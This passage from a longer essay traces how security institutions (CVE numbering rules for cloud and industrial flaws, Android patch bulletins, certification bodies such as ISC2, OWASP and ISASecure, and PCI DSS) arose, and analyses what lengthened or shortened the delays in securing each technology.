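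By 2018 this exclusion was known as INC3. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules* allowed numbers only for flaws in products that were "customer-controlled or customer-installable". The rule suited a list used mainly by administrators deciding what to patch. It became harder to defend as companies moved their systems to the cloud, because a customer might still want to know whether a flaw had exposed its data before the provider fixed it.

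Members of the CVE Board had been discussing a change since about March 2017. A Cisco representative argued that software makers should at least have the option of numbering flaws in their services (CVE Program, 2017). Cisco sold routers that depended entirely on an online management service, so it did not really distinguish between products and services. Kurt Seifried, then at Red Hat, also favoured a change but saw obstacles (CVE Program, 2017). Many providers could hide flaws in their services, and outsiders who tested those services might break the law. The providers that cared most were already paying researchers for reports, so they had less to gain from CVE.

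Seifried later moved to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Seifried and Chin publicly objected to INC3 in *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 1* (August 2018). They argued that without CVE numbers, customers had no good way to track cloud flaws or find workarounds for them.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) allowed a provider that was a CNA to assign a CVE number to a flaw in its own service if customers had to do something about it, and barred anyone else from doing so. In August 2021, researchers at the security company Wiz revealed that they had been able to get the keys to other customers' databases on Microsoft's Cosmos DB service. Microsoft told affected customers to replace their keys but did not assign a CVE number. Wiz has maintained its own database of cloud flaws since 2022.

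In June 2024, Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* announced that the company would number critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to do. It cited new CVE rules, which the board had approved in May and which took effect on 8 August. Two provisions of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), known as CNA Rules 4.0, matter most for the cloud:

- Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to decide whether to number a flaw solely on the type of technology. Its examples include cloud and artificial intelligence.
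- Rule 4.2.2.2 recommends that CNAs publish and number a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if anyone else needs to act on it.

The second provision is only a recommendation. The 2024 rules made a bigger change by dropping the ban on outsiders. If a researcher publishes a cloud flaw and the provider refuses to number it, the researcher can now take the case to a Root. A provider can still avoid a number by quietly fixing a flaw, if nobody else publishes it.

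In November 2024, Google Cloud made a promise similar to Microsoft's, Kovacs reported in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Amazon's commitment is narrower. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* says that Amazon will issue CVEs "that support customers in addressing" flaws in its services, which doesn't clearly include flaws that Amazon has already repaired for everyone. For example, in October 2026 AWS published CVE-2026-110812, a flaw in its Neptune database service that let a logged-in user run their own code and reach the service's internal credentials. Customers who had not enrolled in automatic updates had to upgrade. GCVE, a public database, lists 322 flaws published by AWS, but Amazon also numbers flaws in software that customers download, so the total doesn't show how many were in cloud services.

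Under a further change that took effect on 25 August 2026, a CNA loses its right to decide first if its only channel for requesting a number comes with terms that restrict publication. This could affect cloud providers that pay for reports on condition of secrecy.

### When missing authentication counts as a flaw

Industrial plants also run ordinary office software, which CVE covered from the start. The Microsoft flaw that Slammer exploited in 2003 already had a number, CVE-2002-0649. Flaws in specialised control-system products took longer to appear on the list. One of the earliest, CVE-2006-0059, was published in May 2006 and affected a program that electricity control centres use to exchange data.

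In 2009 the US Department of Homeland Security set up ICS-CERT, a response team for industrial control systems. The team received reports of flaws from researchers, contacted the manufacturers and published warnings that identified the flaws by CVE number. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, now does this work. It also supervises many of the industrial equipment makers that are authorized to assign CVE numbers themselves (CNAs).

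Some industrial flaws were easy to classify but hard to repair. Stuxnet used a password that Siemens had built into its monitoring software, a flaw listed as CVE-2010-2772. Siemens advised customers not to change the password, because doing so could disrupt their plants.

A missing password is harder to classify as a security flaw than a bad one. A controller that obeys any Modbus command is doing what the protocol's designers intended, so its manufacturer can argue that it works correctly and that a CVE number would mark every unit as defective without offering the owner a patch. Some manufacturers took this position on the OT:ICEFALL findings. Researchers can reply that an intruder can still stop a pump the controller runs, and that without a CVE number, a scanner that relies on those numbers will report the controller as free of known flaws.

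The researchers have the better argument, since the list exists to tell people about risks, and CVE's rules mostly support them. Under these rules, CNAs should number a flaw whether or not a fix exists. The rules also allow for changing opinions about what counts as a flaw, and protocols that send data as readable text are given as an example. But manufacturers have some room to refuse. The 2024 rules advised CNAs to treat all insecure default settings as flaws. Since August 2026, CNAs may make an exception for defaults that are well documented and widely known. A manufacturer could use this exception to sell a controller with authentication switched off and not number the flaw, provided it documents the setting clearly in the manual.

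CVE's rules also affect how many numbers such a weakness gets. If there is no secure way to follow a specification, one number covers the specification. If there is a secure way, each vulnerable product gets its own number. On a literal reading, the lack of authentication in Modbus/TCP should have had one number before the Modbus Organization published a secure version in 2018, and could now have hundreds. In practice, numbering has been patchy. In April 2017, 38 years after Modicon developed Modbus, ICS-CERT published CVE-2017-6034 for a flaw in Schneider Electric's own variant of the protocol. The flaw let an eavesdropper record commands such as "stop" and send them again later.

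The number of industrial CVEs is a poor measure of how insecure the equipment is, because a rise may only mean that more researchers are looking for flaws or that the organizations that assign CVE numbers have changed how they count.

INC3 could also have been hard to apply to industrial equipment. In August 2016, a participant in an archived discussion pointed out that customers often own medical devices and factory machines that only the manufacturer may service (CVE Program, 2016). It was unclear whether such machines were "customer-controlled".

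### Phone flaws and slow patches

Phone software runs on a device that the customer owns, so CVE's rules already covered it. Apple's first iPhone security update, on 31 July 2007, listed its fixes by CVE number 32 days after the phone went on sale. In March 2008, seven months before the first Android phone went on sale, the security company Core Security published CVE-numbered flaws in a test version of Android.

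Android's problem was getting fixes to users. Google told phone manufacturers about flaws privately but published no regular bulletin. In July 2015 Joshua Drake of the security company Zimperium announced a group of flaws named Stagefright after the Android component that processes video. An attacker who knew someone's phone number could send a video message that ran code on the phone, in some cases before the owner opened it. Zimperium estimated that 950 million phones were vulnerable. Drake had supplied patches months earlier, and Google had accepted them, but most manufacturers had not yet sent them to customers.

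On 5 August 2015 Google announced monthly security updates for its own Nexus phones and began publishing a monthly bulletin of the flaws repaired. Samsung and LG also promised monthly updates. Android 6, released that October, shows the date of the phone's latest security patches in its settings.

Evidence from before and after the change shows how slowly patches travelled:

- Daniel Thomas, Alastair Beresford and Andrew Rice of the University of Cambridge collected data from more than 20,000 Android phones between 2011 and 2015. On average, 87.7% of phones were exposed to at least one of 11 critical flaws, and a phone received 1.26 updates a year. The owners were volunteers who had installed a research app, so they may not have been typical.
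- Google reported that about half of the Android devices in use at the end of 2016 had not received a security update in the previous year. By then it had been publishing monthly bulletins for 16 months.
- In 2018 Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell of Security Research Labs found that some manufacturers had left out patches that their phones claimed to have. A few had changed the displayed date without installing any patches.

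Google's security bulletins let anyone spot delays by comparing a phone's patch date with Google's list, but Google needed contracts to make other companies deliver the patches. In October 2018 The Verge reported that these contracts now required manufacturers to provide at least four security updates in a popular phone's first year.

### Lags for new institutions and extended ones

The table distinguishes new institutions, such as CVE and ICS-CERT, from extensions, which apply the existing CVE list to another technology, with or without a change in the list's rules. Android's bulletins are a new process at one company and use CVE's numbers.

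| Event | Type | Years from deployment | Years from first matching attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web:** CVE opens, September 1999 | New institution | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| **iPhone:** first CVE numbers, July 2007 | Extension, same rules | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| **Android:** first CVE numbers, March 2008 | Extension, same rules | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| **Android:** public monthly bulletins, August 2015 | New company process | 6.8 | 4.4 |
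| **Industrial:** early CVE number, May 2006 | Extension, same rules | 27 | 6 |
| **Industrial:** ICS-CERT, 2009 | New institution | 30 | 9 |
| **Cloud:** providers may number some flaws in their own services, March 2020 | Extension, new rule | 14.0 | −3.2 |
| **Cloud:** CNA Rules 4.0, August 2024 | Extension, new rule | 18.4 | 1.2 |

The matching attacks are phf for the web, Maroochy for industrial systems, Ikee for the iPhone, and DroidDream for Android. Ikee was a worm that spread between modified iPhones in November 2009 by using their default password. DroidDream was malware that exploited flaws in the Android operating system in March 2011.

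For the cloud, the table measures the lag from an intrusion that began in May 2023, when attackers used a stolen key and a flaw in Microsoft's online email service to read mail at about 25 organisations, including US government departments. This gives a lag of at least 1.2 years. The table doesn't use the earlier examples, the spam of 2008 and the Code Spaces break-in, because neither is known to have involved a flaw in Amazon's own software.

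The Maroochy attack is an imperfect starting point for the industrial rows because it involved missing authentication, which CVE has never numbered consistently. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, exploited numbered flaws. If we measure from its discovery instead, ICS-CERT was created about a year before the starting point.

An existing institution helped greatly with phones but very little with the cloud. Phone flaws got numbers almost immediately because phones resembled the computers that CVE's editors had in mind when they wrote the rules. Cloud services did not, so the rules had to change. That took the board more than seven years, from the start of its INC3 debate until CNA Rules 4.0 took effect, whereas MITRE had gone from proposing CVE to publishing the list in eight months. Incentives probably explain part of the difference. The toolmakers on the original board needed a shared list to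 make their products work together, while cloud providers had little to gain from publishing flaws they had already repaired.

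## When security professions organised around each technology

A CVE number helps only if somebody knows how to test for the flaw, repair it and keep it out of the next product. Three kinds of organisation spread that knowledge. Guidance communities publish advice for anyone to use, personal certification bodies examine people, and product certification bodies test equipment or services. When a security profession arrived depends heavily on which kind of organisation is counted. A guidance community for the cloud formed less than three years after Amazon opened S3, but a full certification for cloud security staff took nine years.

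### What each kind of body needs

A guidance community needs a few knowledgeable people and a way for them to talk. It can start before experts agree, because nobody fails an exam or loses a sale if its first advice is wrong. It also costs very little. In 2012, the mobile-phone project of OWASP, a volunteer organisation for web security, requested $3,000 for community liaison as one item in a funding application (OWASP, *Projects Reboot 2012*).

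A body that certifies individuals needs more agreement, because its exam questions must have right answers. According to the National Academies' *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, written for the US government in 2013, an occupation is more ready for certification if it has a stable core of knowledge, clear job boundaries, a career ladder and agreed ethical standards. There should also be evidence that its workers lack something certification would supply.

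The National Academies' *Approaches to Professionalization* distinguishes certificates from certifications. A certificate shows that someone passed an exam on a course, and it usually lasts for life. A certification expires unless the holder renews it, and the issuer can withdraw it for misconduct. The issuer also has to study what predicts success in the job before writing the certification exam.

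Candidates are more willing to pay for certification if employers ask for it. The US Defense Department created demand by requiring its information security staff to hold an industry certification suited to their job. The department's list has 28 certifications, according to the Software Engineering Institute.

A product certification body needs written requirements precise enough for a laboratory to test products against. It also needs buyers who prefer certified products, because otherwise manufacturers have little reason to pay for the tests.

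### ISC2, FIRST and GIAC

The oldest of these bodies deal with computer security in general. Security practitioners had wanted a common certification since the mid-1980s, and several groups of them began planning one in November 1988. The Morris worm spread that month, but it was probably not the reason, given the earlier demand. The groups founded the consortium now known as ISC2 in 1989, finished a first outline of what a practitioner should know in 1992, and launched the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) in 1994. Nearly 50 people earned it in the first year, and more than 165,000 held it 30 years later, according to ISC2 (2024).

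The Morris worm led to FIRST, a forum for the teams that respond to attacks. CERT/CC and other teams had formed after the worm, but they struggled to cooperate across different languages, time zones and working practices. A second worm, Wank, exposed the problem in October 1989, and the teams formed FIRST in 1990, according to FIRST's own history. Its members are teams, not individuals, and they exchange information about attacks that may still be going on. That requires trust. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes the responders as a tight-knit community that struggled to keep up with attacks but could not easily trust newcomers.

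GIAC, founded in 1999, issues certifications in narrower technical skills. According to GIAC, it launched its first certification in 2000 and certified about 1,000 people in its first year. Its exams match courses from the SANS Institute, an affiliated training company.

People who secured websites could therefore earn a general qualification before any group had formed around web security.

### OWASP's work on the web and phones

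OWASP, originally the Open Web Application Security Project, began with a mailing-list suggestion that somebody define a standard way to test web applications. In a message that OWASP has archived, Mark Curphey announced the project on 24 September 2001, with a request for volunteers and a website he called "quick and dirty". At the official launch that November, Curphey (2001) explained in *Announcement : The Open Web Application Security Project* that customers needed a standard because a company that paid for a security review might get a full reading of its code or "a consultant pressing 'scan now' on an automated tool".

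OWASP published its first Top Ten, a list of the most critical web application flaws, on 13 January 2003. *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities* (Williams, 2003) pointed out that firewalls and encryption don't stop attacks on these flaws, because the attacks arrive inside legitimate web requests. The list covered only the flaws developers should worry about most. OWASP published a full set of requirements in 2008, the Application Security Verification Standard, which arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* describes as detailed enough for code reviews and purchasing contracts.

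OWASP's mobile project began in the third quarter of 2010 (Mannino, Zusman and Lanier, 2011, *OWASP Top 10 Mobile Risks*). It released a draft list of the top ten mobile risks on 23 September 2011 and a final one in 2014 (OWASP, *Mobile Security Project Archive*). It also worked on guidelines for app developers with the EU's cybersecurity agency, which published them (ENISA, 2011). The first full version of the project's testable requirements, the Mobile Application Security Verification Standard (MASVS), came out on 13 January 2018 (OWASP, 2018, *Mobile App Security Verification Standard Release 1.0*).

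Having an existing organisation helped the mobile project start about three years after the iPhone went on sale, whereas OWASP came ten years after the web. It did not help the project finish faster, as both efforts took about seven years from first announcement to a full set of requirements. The mobile project is still filling gaps. In August 2026 it released the first stable version of a catalogue of 78 weaknesses that links MASVS requirements to their tests, according to NowSecure (2026), which sells mobile security testing.

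### The Cloud Security Alliance

Jim Reavis called for an organisation to secure cloud computing in a talk to security executives in Las Vegas in November 2008. He and Nils Puhlmann then drafted a mission, and meetings with industry leaders in early December made the Cloud Security Alliance official, according to its own history. Dozens of volunteers wrote its first guidance in time for a large security conference in 2009. Dave Cullinane, eBay's security chief and a co-founder, wanted security leaders involved "at this early stage" so that companies would build good practice into their cloud systems as they adopted them, according to the Alliance's launch announcement.

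The Alliance soon began testing people's knowledge of cloud security. In 2010 it published a detailed list of security controls for cloud services and introduced the Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge (CCSK), an exam based largely on its own guidance. In 2015 the Alliance and ISC2 introduced the Certified Cloud Security Professional (CCSP). The CCSP also requires work experience and regular renewal, so it is a certification as the National Academies define the term.

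For cloud providers, the Alliance first set up STAR, a public registry where they describe their security practices. The Alliance's history dates the registry to 2012, but its *Industry Leadership* gives 2011. A provider can fill in its own entry. STAR Certification, in which an outside auditor checks the provider, began in 2013.

### ISASecure and the GICSP

In industrial control systems, the ISA99 standards committee, formed in 2002, brought together the people who wrote security guidance. Oil companies and equipment makers then founded ISASecure in 2007 to certify products. ISASecure lists BP, Chevron and ExxonMobil's research arm among its founders, alongside suppliers such as Honeywell and Siemens, so the largest customers and the companies that would pay for the tests were involved from the start.

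The IEC did not publish its security requirements for individual industrial products until 2019, so ISASecure developed its own. It was still asking for comments on a draft in August 2008. On 13 June 2011, Honeywell announced the first certified product, a controller that shuts down a plant safely in an emergency. The testing company exida (2011) had checked the device's security features, whether it kept working when it received abnormal network traffic, and how Honeywell developed its software. ISASecure's *2024 Year in Review* dates the start of certification to 2010, which may be when the scheme opened.

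The certification for people, the Global Industrial Cyber Security Professional (GICSP), took less than a year to create. Representatives of four oil companies, several equipment suppliers and SANS planned it in early 2013, according to GIAC's *The GICSP* (2016). An expert panel met in Houston that May and began deciding what the exam should cover. Vigilance Security Magazine's *New Industrial Control Systems Cyber Security Certification in Development* reports that the panel's work would lead to a survey of people in the industry to check the content against their duties. GIAC released the exam on 5 December, according to its *New Industrial Control Systems Cyber Security Certification Exam is Now Available* (2013).

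ISC2 had needed about five years to produce the CISSP, but GIAC already knew how to run exams, SANS could supply a course, and the industrial exam's backers included large employers. The industrial certification therefore came late mostly because nobody had wanted one earlier.

### Lags for the three kinds of body

Each of these bodies covers a whole technology, so the table counts from the first attack of any kind on that technology, rather than from the first attack on a particular weakness. The attacks are phf for the web, the 2008 spam for the cloud, the Ikee worm of 2009 for phones, and Maroochy for industrial systems. A whole number means that at least one of the dates is accurate only to the year.

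| Event | Years from deployment | Years from first attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Guidance communities** | | |
| Web: OWASP, September 2001 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| Cloud: Cloud Security Alliance, December 2008 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Phones: OWASP's mobile project, third quarter of 2010 | about 3 | under 1 |
| Industrial: ISA99, 2002 | 23 | 2 |
| **Certification of people** | | |
| Cloud: CCSK, 2010 | 4 | 2 |
| Cloud: CCSP, 2015 | 9 | 7 |
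| Industrial: GICSP, December 2013 | 34 | 13 |
| **Certification of products and services** | | |
| Cloud: STAR Certification, 2013 | 7 | 5 |
| Industrial: ISASecure founded, 2007 | 28 | 7 |
| Industrial: first ISASecure certificate, June 2011 | 32 | 11 |

The table has no certification rows for the web or phones because general qualifications already covered much of the work, and no specialised qualification clearly marks the start of a profession. GIAC had a smartphone forensics certification by 2019, for example, but it is more about recovering evidence from phones than securing them.

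Guidance came before personal certification in cloud and industrial security, the two technologies with dates for both. The gap was one to two years for the CCSK, six to seven for the CCSP and 11 for the GICSP. Two technologies are too few to establish a rule, but there is good reason to expect this order, since an exam needs agreed material to test. General security only partly follows this pattern. A year before FIRST existed, practitioners founded ISC2 to certify people, but they still had to agree on a body of knowledge before they could hold an exam. The timing of product certification varied. In cloud security it came between the two personal certifications, and in industrial security it came before the only one in the table.

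The short lags before guidance communities formed also slightly understate the wait for detailed guidance, because a new community may have none to offer. ISA99 formed 11 years before the 2013 standard that set requirements for whole control systems. The Cloud Security Alliance had its list of controls within about two years, but this early guidance did not save Code Spaces in 2014.

### Whether the Top Ten made injection flaws rarer

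Injection flaws, such as the one at Guess, let an intruder's input run as a command. The 2003 Top Ten, as relayed by Frank (2003), had separate entries for command injection and cross-site scripting. The 2025 edition combines these and other types into one category, which ranks fifth, down from third in 2021 (OWASP, 2025).

That fall is weak evidence of progress. A category can drop in the ranking just because others have grown, and injection still has more CVE numbers than any other category on the list. OWASP also changes its method between editions. Its data covered about 30 types of weakness in 2017, almost 400 in 2021 and 589 in 2025. The 2025 data came from over 2.8 million applications, but they are not a random sample, because companies that test software donated the data. OWASP fills two of the ten places from a survey of practitioners, because testing data can lag years behind new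 kinds of attack.

Injection flaws may well have become rarer in new programs for another reason: most developers now build on frameworks, which are packages of ready-made code. A good framework sends a visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database can't run the text as a command. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a review of the list by the security consultancy NVISO, observes that developers now almost have to make an extra effort to introduce SQL injection or cross-site scripting.

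The Top Ten may have encouraged framework makers to add these protections, but it's hard to tell how much. It became available to everyone on the same day, so there is no comparison group of developers without it, as there was for the US order on federal websites.

Other guidance has the same problem. The CIS Controls, a popular list of general security measures, have a reputation for stopping known attacks. That reputation rests partly on the US State Department's comparison of an early version with 3,085 attacks it had suffered in fiscal year 2009. *A Critical View on CIS Controls* (2019) objects that nobody published the data, so outsiders can't check the result.

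### Whether certification improves security

In 2010, 16 years after the CISSP certification launched, the United States had no established career field in cybersecurity, according to *A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity*, a report by a commission at the Washington think tank CSIS. The commission thought the existing certifications created a "dangerously false sense of security". It said they put too much weight on documenting compliance and too little on reducing risk, according to SC Magazine's *United States lacking adequate cyber workforce*.

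ISC2, which sells the CISSP certification, responded with a survey of 700 security professionals. Kubota reported for Federal News Radio that 69% of them did not believe a government-run board of examiners would close the gap between certifications and the skills employers needed. This finding is an argument against the commission's remedy, but it doesn't show that people with a CISSP protect their employers better.

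Exams of this kind also reward memory. The GICSP had 115 questions in three hours, according to Dale Peterson's *Friday News Notes* (2013), which leaves about a minute and a half for each. A candidate could do well without having secured a plant. GIAC (2019) says its exams test practical concepts as well as theory. Both GIAC and ISC2 point to outside accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. The CISSP had held this accreditation for 20 years by 2024, according to ISC2's *Why CISSP Is the Gold Standard* (2024). Accreditors check how an organisation designs and runs its exams, so accreditation is better evidence that the exams are prepared carefully than that they measure the right skills.

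Employers want certified staff. Cyber Security Hub's *Certifications A Part Of ‘Vicious Circle’ In Cyber Security Space?* cites a count of 78,523 job openings that asked for a CISSP, when 76,413 people held one. But an employer may ask for a certification because it has no better way to judge applicants. The National Academies thought certifications most useful to small organisations without an expert to hire staff, and warned that relying on them too much could screen out talented self-taught people. Some participants in the Academies' workshops left certifications off their résumés because certain employers thought less of applicants who listed them.

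Exams also go out of date while experts are still agreeing on their content. The research and advisory firm IANS and a recruitment firm surveyed 515 security professionals. IANS's *The Cybersecurity Skills Gap Isn’t What You Think* (2026) concludes that the work is changing faster than certification requirements. Both firms sell help with staffing, so they have an interest in saying that employers are hiring badly.

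Most of these organisations have ties to commercial interests. SANS is the only seller of GIAC's exams. Jeff Williams, who announced OWASP's first Top Ten, ran Aspect Security, which sold web application security services, and a later edition of the list thanks the company for starting and leading it. The Cloud Security Alliance's founding companies included the security vendors Qualys and Zscaler. The advice can still be right. OWASP gives its material away, so a company can use the Top Ten without hiring anyone, and the oil companies that helped plan the GICSP were its future customers. But these commercial interests are a reason to distrust the sellers' own estimates of how much good they do.

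None of this evidence compares break-ins at similar organisations with and without certified staff. Even that comparison could mislead, because an organisation that pays for certifications probably spends more on security in other ways.

Products are easier to study because researchers can take them apart. Yet *sec-certs* (2023), a study of two widely used schemes for certifying security products, describes earlier research as mostly qualitative, anecdotal or limited in scope. OT:ICEFALL found basic flaws in many certified industrial products. Dale Peterson, a control-system security consultant, had questioned parts of ISASecure certification as early as 2011. Tofino Security's *Honeywell Leads ICS and SCADA World with ISASecure Certifications* (2011) replied that even the lowest level was much harder to pass than a test of how a device handles network traffic. Peterson and Tofino can both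 be right, since a demanding test may still not cover a proprietary protocol. A certified controller can also be installed in a badly configured plant, and ISASecure has since added a programme that assesses operating sites.

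## What shortened and lengthened the delays

The waits described above range from 12 days for the agreement to set up CERT/CC to 47 years so far for controllers that check who sent a command. Seven causes could explain this range. Writing a standard often took only a few years once work had begun, but getting most people to use it could take decades, so the causes that affect adoption matter most.

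### Who bears the loss

People tend to protect a system badly when somebody else pays for its failure. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, gives the example of bank cards. When an American customer disputed a transaction, the bank had to refund the money or show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks generally got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure and that customers who complained were mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, probably because their staff knew nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless.

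Buyers can't easily correct this, because they can't see how secure a product is. Anderson and Moore borrow an argument about used cars from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. A buyer who can't tell them apart might offer the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls towards $1,000. Software makers that spend more on security likewise struggle to get customers to pay for it.

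The slow spread of HTTPS fits this explanation, since site owners had to pay for certificates that protected their visitors from eavesdropping. Industrial equipment fits in part, since the maker of a controller doesn't pay to clean up a sewage spill after an attack.

But people also neglect risks to themselves. Code Spaces left its whole business open to anyone who got into one control panel. After the Capital One breach, many of Amazon's customers still left the older metadata service on even though their programs no longer used it. Making someone liable helps only if that person notices the risk and knows what to do about it.

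### Early adopters gain little

Some protections are worth little until other people have them too. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, turned this into a model. Each user pays a fixed cost to adopt and receives a benefit that grows with the share of users who have already adopted. In the version they use most, the benefit is

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1.

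Here x is the share of users who have adopted, and M is the benefit to each user once everyone has. Because of the logarithm, each new adopter adds less benefit than the one before.

Suppose 1,000 companies could adopt a way of signing their messages. If one unit of benefit is worth $100 a year and M is 3, each company gains $300 a year when all of them adopt it. The table compares yearly costs of $200 and $100. The dollar figures are invented.

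| Companies that have adopted | Yearly benefit to each | Net gain if the cost is $200 | Net gain if the cost is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 | −$198 | −$98 |
| 10% | $107 | −$93 | $7 |
| 34% | $201 | $1 | $101 |
| 50% | $236 | $36 | $136 |
| 100% | $300 | $100 | $200 |

If adopting costs $200, every company would be $100 better off if all of them adopted, but the first to adopt would lose $198, so nobody starts. Adoption sustains itself only once more than about 34% of companies have adopted. Halving the cost lowers that threshold to 9%.

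An order to adopt can succeed or fail depending on the cost of complying. Suppose a regulator forces 10% of the companies to adopt. If adopting costs $200, the rest still lose by joining, and adoption stops at 10%. If it costs $100, the rest gain by joining, and adoption spreads to everyone.

Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, but Ozment and Schechter found that it did not spread much further. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for web servers, while .com alone had 40 million registered names. Let's Encrypt later made certificates free and removed most of the work of setting them up.

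Authentication is harder to start than the table suggests. If Bob receives an unsigned message from Alice, he can't tell whether it is forged or Alice hasn't adopted signatures. Signatures don't protect him if he accepts unsigned messages, but if he rejects them all, he loses contact with everyone who hasn't adopted signatures. Suppose losing contact costs him $300 a year when nobody else signs, and this cost falls steadily to zero as adoption reaches 100%. The tipping point then rises from 9% to about 53%, even with the cheaper $100 system.

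SSH, an encrypted way to log in to a distant computer, avoided this problem. Most people used it to reach their own employer's servers, so a company got nearly the full benefit even if no one else switched. SSH programs also record which servers have identified themselves before, so they can check for identification from those servers on later connections. IPsec, which can encrypt any internet traffic, spread in a similar way on companies' private networks, but that did little to encourage its use elsewhere.

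Adoption can be slow even when the first adopter gets the whole benefit. Like a company adopting SSH, a water utility owns both ends of the connection and could use the secure version of Modbus without waiting for other utilities, yet hardly any do. Amazon's customers didn't need to wait for one another to adopt the safer metadata service either.

### One owner or a committee

A single company can change its product when its managers decide to, but a committee has to persuade people whose interests differ, which can take years. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, examined 5,707 IETF documents published since 2001. The median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. Over that period, documents went through more drafts and their authors exchanged messages with more people, but the documents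 did not get longer.

*Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, published by the RFC Editor, found that the average document took three years and four months, of which the working group spent two years and ten months. Final review and editing took three to four months each, so faster editing would not have saved much time.

Newer figures don't show a return to the pace of 2001. Huston (2024), in *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, counted 2,185 current drafts in February 2024. They had been in the IETF's repository for an average of 825 days, and a few had been there for about 15 years. This average isn't comparable with the publication times above, because the drafts were still unpublished and many will never become standards. Ramirez (2025), in *Behind the drafts*, reports that the number of documents published each year is falling.

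Companies find it harder to agree on a standard when they stand to profit from the choice. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) links a slowdown at the IETF between 1993 and 2003 to disputes over who would profit from each standard. A company whose own design becomes the standard avoids having to redesign its products and may collect licence fees, so it has a reason to hold out for that design.

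This effect is hard to separate from the difficulty of the technical work. In the 2010 version of the paper, Simcoe compared standards with the other documents that IETF committees publish. The other documents go through the same process as standards, but companies have less reason to fight over them. Standards took 774 days on average and the other documents 595. The gap widened by 7.8 days for each percentage point increase in a committee's share of private-sector participants. That share grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which adds 234 days, or about eight months.

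The comparison is good but not perfect, since authors can move a disputed proposal out of the standards process. Not all delay is wasteful, either. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes standards committees as a war of attrition, in which the side willing to wait longest wins. If the people with the best design also hold out longest, waiting selects a better standard. But sometimes everyone would be better off if the committee picked a proposal at random on the first day.

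Apple and Amazon released fixes within months of the Path and Capital One scandals, much faster than the IETF typically publishes a document. But an extra eight months, or even three years, is a small part of the 25 years HTTPS took to carry most browsing.

Single owners can also be slow to decide. Anderson and Moore observe that companies building a new platform commonly neglect security until they have won the market, because they need outside developers and security rules make those developers' work harder. This may partly explain why Android kept its all-or-nothing permission list for seven years. Some groups do agree quickly, as CVE's editorial board did when its toolmakers needed a shared list.

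How a committee works also affects the delay. The IETF expected proposals to come with working programs, while the international committees behind the Open Systems Interconnection model tried to finish their specifications first. Bucknall and colleagues note that by the early 1990s many of those committees were coordinating by email over the internet protocols they meant to replace.

### A shocking incident

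An attack that makes the news gives managers a reason to spend money and shortens arguments about whether a threat is real. Within weeks, the Morris worm led to a response team and Stagefright led to monthly Android bulletins. Microsoft made broader changes after the Code Red and Nimda worms of 2001. Bill Gates told staff in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features, and an August 2004 update to Windows XP turned on its firewall by default.

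In each of these cases one organisation could act alone. Securing the domain name system instead depends on many separate domain owners. In July 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky revealed a practical way to plant false addresses in the servers that look up domain names. DNSSEC signatures would have stopped it. A few organisations decided quickly to adopt them. In August 2008 the US government ordered its agencies to sign their .gov domains by December 2009, and in July 2010 the operators of the system's top level signed it. Eighteen years after Kaminsky's announcement, most other domain owners still haven't signed their domains.

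Industrial systems had even more dramatic warnings. The first general ISA99 standard appeared seven years after the Maroochy attack, and Modbus got authentication eight years after researchers discovered Stuxnet. The attacks may have started the work on standards, but still no one had the power to replace equipment in other people's plants.

Organized security work can also begin without a famous incident, as when practitioners set up the Cloud Security Alliance before any famous break-in at a cloud customer. Counting famous incidents exaggerates their influence, because people are more likely to remember an attack that led to a new law or institution than one that changed nothing.

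### The payment-card rules

A powerful buyer or business partner can require security even when no law does. For example, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers every business that stores, processes or transmits card numbers.

At first each card company had its own rules, so a shop that accepted several brands had to satisfy several programmes. Visa's programme took effect in the United States in 2001. The companies published a common standard on 15 December 2004. In September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. The standard's 12 main requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks, limiting which staff can see them, and testing systems regularly.

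The council writes the rules but doesn't punish anyone. Enforcement goes through a chain of contracts:

1. A card company requires the banks that handle shops' card payments to make sure those shops comply.
2. Each bank puts the same duty into its contracts with shops.
3. A shop proves compliance every year. The largest, with more than six million transactions a year on one card brand, undergo a full assessment. Most smaller ones fill in a questionnaire.
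4. If a shop fails to comply, the card company can fine the bank, which usually passes the fine on. The bank can also stop handling the shop's payments.

This chain moves some of the loss onto the business that can prevent it. It also brought quick results once the card companies applied pressure. In December 2006 Visa offered banks $20 million in rewards and threatened them with fines of up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not proved compliance. Visa reported that 77% of the largest US merchants had proved compliance by the end of 2007.

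The card rules also sped up other standards. They required web developers to follow guidance such as OWASP's, which made a volunteer project's advice contractually binding. They also gave businesses until June 2018 to stop relying on SSL and early TLS, almost three years before the IETF retired TLS 1.0.

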